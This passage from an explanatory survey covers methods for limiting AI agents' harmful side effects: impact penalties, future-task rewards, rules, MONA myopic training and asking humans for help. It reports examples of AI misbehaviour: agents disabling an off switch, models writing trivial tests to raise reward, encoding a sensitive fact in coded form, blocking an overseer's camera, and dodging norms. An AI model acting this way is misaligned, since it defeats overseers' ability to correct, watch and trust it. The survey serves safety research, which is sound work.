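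The tests also favored the penalties, because for each penalty in each world the researchers picked the λ that performed best on a hidden score reflecting what the designer really wanted. A designer who could measure that score in a real building would have little need for a general penalty.

An agent that uses a stepwise inaction baseline has to look ahead to catch delayed effects. If it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state and compare the two futures. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this still fails. An agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The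 agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it.

One recommendation is to return to comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, which gives it a reason to close the door. But the same baseline led the other agent to put the vase it had rescued back on the belt. In both cases the agent cancels an effect of its own earlier action. We want it to undo the open door but not the rescue. That distinction depends on which effects are good, so it seems unlikely that any choice of baseline could make it.

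### Keeping other tasks possible

The 2020 proposal rewards the agent for leaving later tasks achievable. It assumes that a new task with an unknown goal will follow the present one in the same world. If the agent could reach a goal in n steps, that goal contributes γⁿ, and the extra reward is proportional to the average contribution over all possible goals. Breaking a vase lowers the reward because any future task involving the vase becomes impossible.

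On its own, this gives the agent a reason to take the sushi, since somebody might later want a task done with it. So a baseline comes in here too. If an agent that had done nothing would need n′ steps, the contribution becomes

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

With γ = 0.9, n = 2 and n′ = 4, the goal contributes 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If doing nothing would make the goal unreachable, the goal contributes 0 regardless of what the agent does, so the agent no longer gains reward by saving the sushi.

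Krakovna and colleagues tested this in the sushi world, a world with a vase in the agent's path, the box world, and two puzzles in which pushing boxes against walls is the quickest way to collect coins. The figures are the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
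| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned approximation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

This result is cleaner than the 2018 one because the weight was chosen without the hidden score, as the largest that still let the agent do its task. The drawback is the computation required. The exact method failed to run on a puzzle with three boxes, and the approximation that ran there left about a third of the side effects. The tests also omitted the vase on the conveyor belt, where this kind of baseline had caused offsetting.

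A future-task reward assigns a terminal value to other people's purposes, so it can correct for a planning horizon that ends with the current task. It can also help the robot with its own later tasks. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot that considers one task at a time puts a block in a blue region, then has to move it again because the next task requires that region. A planner that estimates the effort later tasks will take puts the block out of the way at the start.

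### Attainable utility and its successors

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, replaces reachable states with a list of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let $a_0$ be doing nothing. The agent maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

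If doing nothing leaves two goals attainable at 4 and 6, and trapping a box changes these to 1 and 6, the fraction is 3/10. The goals don't have to relate to what people want. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated goals produced cautious behaviour that still got the task done, plausibly because wrecking a room changes what is achievable for almost any goal.

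Taking the absolute value penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising any change also discourages beneficial ones. For example, a robot would be penalised for freeing a jammed fire exit, because more places would then be within reach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead uses stepwise inaction and penalises only changes for the worse, averaged over several imagined value functions.

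Choosing λ is hard with all these penalties. If it is too low the agent ignores side effects, and if it is too high the agent does nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. After each action, λ changes by

$$\eta(\ell-\alpha)$$

where ℓ is the loss observed, α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, one violation raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes nineteen harmless steps to cancel one violation. The penalty no longer needs auxiliary goals. Any set of "overseers" will do, and each one scores the proposed action and the safe baseline action.

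The tests used text adventure games that involve choices about lying, stealing and harming others. Five small language models oversaw a larger one. The results are for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

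Removing the first 40% or so of the violations did not reduce reward, but removing most of the rest reduced it substantially. Counting violations is closer to a moral measure than counting trapped boxes, although the larger model itself detected the violations, in separate calls. The safest action scores 0% by definition, because the count includes only violations that the agent could have avoided.

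Self-adjustment lets harm happen and then tightens, which Overman and Bayati say makes it less suited to very rare catastrophes. Late detection of harm also raises their upper bound on the average violation rate. If losses come to light up to D steps late, the bound after T steps rises by D/T, so a delay of 50 steps in a run of 100 adds 50 percentage points.

### What penalties miss

Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that these methods rely on the agent's own representation of the world, which is a serious limit when the model is coarse. If the disinfecting robot has one state for all rooms and no feature for anybody's health, injuring someone doesn't make any state in its model unreachable, so the penalty is zero. Such penalties mostly help with harm that the model can represent but the objective ignores. Saisubramanian and colleagues also say that the methods they reviewed generally target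 effects that are significant but not safety-critical.

Another objection is moral, since a planner that measures its impact from inaction gets no penalty for standing by. Winfield's robot would not be penalized for letting the other robot drive into the hole, and if any change were penalized, it might be penalized for the rescue. The best reply is that a baseline isn't meant as a standard of good conduct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses inaction as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a level of performance to match. Designers who want the robot to attempt rescues have to include rescue in the task reward.

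Inaction can also be a bad reference point for measuring harm. Krakovna and colleagues note that a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would not be penalized for spilling coffee inside the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but somebody has to write a suitable default for each kind of machine.

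### Rules and cheap heuristics

Designers can also prohibit some actions. In Kanwal and colleagues' framework, any plan that breaks a rule scores minus infinity, and the planner picks the best remaining plan. Rules protect against bad forecasts, as the file-deleting agent showed, and they also reduce computation. If the moderator may sanction only the two extremists, the 32 possible sets of users to sanction at each step shrink to four, and the number of seven-step plans falls from about 34 billion to 16,384. Of the three policies that Kanwal and colleagues compared, this rule allows only sanctioning the extremists and doing nothing, so even a planner with H = 2 chooses correctly.

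Kanwal and colleagues point out that a planner's rules permit fewer plans as it represents more people or looks further ahead. For example, if a rule forbids any plan that ever makes a user more polarized, a planner with a long horizon may find that every plan breaks it, including doing nothing. The planner then needs a way to choose among forbidden plans, which Kolker and colleagues' planner has.

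A more common difficulty is a case the rule's author didn't foresee. "Knock, and treat the room if nobody answers" fails when the occupant is deaf. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine and colleagues propose treating rules as one tool among several. Their ideal is to do what everyone affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Working this out takes a lot of time and computation, so the system approximates it with heuristics that need less of both, and spends more effort on cases where the heuristics are likely to be wrong.

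A rough calculation shows when the extra effort is worthwhile. Suppose the knocking rule gives the wrong answer in one room in 10,000, and count a mistake as a loss of 50 and opening the door to look as a loss of 0.1. Looking in every room would prevent an average loss of 0.005 per room, which is less than 0.1, so the rule is good enough. If the light is on and the chance of a mistake rises to 1 in 100, looking prevents an average loss of 0.5 and is worthwhile. But this works only if the robot's model treats the light as relevant. A coarse model can omit the signs that a case is unusual, just as it omits the person, and the robot then applies the knocking rule with full confidence.

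Letting the planner override rules brings back the problem the rules were meant to solve. The file-deleting agent would have overridden its rule every time, because it always predicted a benefit. A cautious design would let further planning add restrictions but not remove any without a person's permission. This would sometimes stop a robot from entering a locked room to help someone, so the design suits machines that can quickly contact a person who can give permission.

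Planners can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. A robot that has to knock on closed doors might prop them open to avoid knocking. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) treats "norm avoidance" as a distinct risk for agents trained with norms and compares several ways of limiting it.

### A short horizon as a safeguard

A short horizon can also prevent harm, because a system trained on distant rewards may discover long strategies that its designers wouldn't want. Disabling an off switch is a simple example, since the agent benefits from it only later.

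Farquhar and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it. Their method adjusts an action only according to its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how good it will prove:

$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: }r_t+A(s_t,a_t)$$

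Here A is the approval, which the overseer gives without waiting for the result. The agent can still take actions that bring benefits later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

In one of the MONA paper's three settings, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the final reward depends on passing those tests. As an invented example, suppose the program passes 60% of thorough tests and 100% of trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards writing trivial tests because they lead to a higher final reward. With MONA, the reward for the first step depends on the overseer's rating of the tests. If the overseer rates thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests.

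The second setting was a two-step loan review, where a model could pass on a sensitive fact about the applicant in coded form. In the third, a simulated robot pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera, and the robot could get more reward by blocking the camera. Ordinary training produced the unwanted strategy in each setting, and MONA avoided it. The overseer didn't have to detect the strategy, because MONA never rewarded the first step for the reward it would lead to later.

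MONA was tested in small settings built to contain a known multi-step trick. It does not protect against tricks that fit within one step, such as an explanation that wins approval by misleading the overseer. And if the overseer rates actions after seeing how they turned out, approval for the first step reflects the later reward, so training can again reward multi-step tricks.

The main drawback is that the overseer must now look ahead instead of the planner. If the overseer foresees the harm from the action worth +2 now and −5 at t = 3, they add −5, which brings the total to −3, and training discourages the action. If they miss the harm, they add 0, and training encourages the same short-sighted choice that a planner with H = 3 makes. The overseer also has to recognise good investments, or the agent will learn to pass up actions worth −2 now and +5 later.

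A system trained on its overseers' judgments may do worse than one trained on actual results, especially where it could plan better than the overseers. Designers accept this loss deliberately, which seems worthwhile when a hidden long-range strategy could do serious damage, but not when the main danger is slow harm that the overseers can't foresee either.

### Asking when the forecast is uncertain

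Having an overseer judge every action during training takes a lot of human effort, but a deployed planner can save its questions for when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential early method for robots that plan with a language model. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it lists possible next actions, and the language model gives each a probability. The robot acts if only one option is plausible and otherwise asks for help.

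The designer decides which options count as plausible by using a calibration set of situations with known right answers. Suppose there are 99 situations and the designer wants the list of plausible options to include the right one at least 90% of the time. The designer ranks the situations by the probability the model gave to the right answer, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th probability as the threshold. If that is 0.3, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. It asks if the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal one gets 0.45, because both stay on the list, but goes ahead if they get 0.8 and 0.1.

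The guarantee is an average over situations like those in the calibration set. It doesn't hold for a new kind of building, and it doesn't limit how bad the remaining 10% of errors can be. A coarse model is a harder problem because it can be wrong with high confidence. If Gupta's account is correct, the Google agent that lost his files treated the new folder as already there, so nothing would have prompted it to ask whether the folder existed.

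In an invented version of the rooms example, ten of 1,000 rooms are occupied. The robot is unsure about 30 rooms, including eight of the occupied ones. It asks a person about each of the 30, with a penalty of 0.2 per question, and the person is right 95% of the time.

| | Value | Expected number of occupied rooms treated |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every room | 490 | 10 |
| Ask about the 30 doubtful rooms | 863 | 2.4 |
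| Know exactly which rooms are occupied | 990 | 0 |

Letting the robot ask a person recovers most of the loss. Of the 2.4 remaining accidents, 2 happen in rooms the robot never asked about and only 0.4 come from wrong answers. Improving how the robot decides when to ask would therefore prevent many more accidents than training the person to answer better.

Current agents may have to be taught explicitly when to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training small tool-using agents on examples of what not to do. On new tasks with an ambiguous contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper connects this result with earlier work in which agents learned how to handle vague requests by training on examples of good clarifying questions. Punishing wrong guesses apparently isn't enough to teach an agent that it can ask.

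Human feedback is also limited. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that it can be slow, biased and tiring to give. It can also be wrong, as when the Waymo worker misjudged the school bus. Asking about everything would probably make people less careful. The restrictive planners that Saisubramanian and colleagues review limit the burden by first looking for a plan that changes nothing doubtful. They ask only if there isn't one.

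The table matches each choice to the error it addresses and gives the condition on which it most depends.

| Design choice | Error it addresses | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Wrong probabilities in the model, including averages over merged states | The set of models includes one that predicts the harm |
| Side-effect penalty | Harm that the model represents but the objective omits | The model has the relevant feature and the baseline suits the task |
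| Future-task reward | A horizon that ends with the current task | The harm makes some represented goal harder to reach |
| Fixed rules | Short horizons and coarse models, in familiar situations | The author foresaw the kind of case |
| Short-horizon training with approval | Harmful strategies learned from distant rewards | The overseer can foresee what the agent's training ignores |
| Asking a person | Gaps in the model or the horizon that leave the planner uncertain | The planner is uncertain in the cases where it is wrong |
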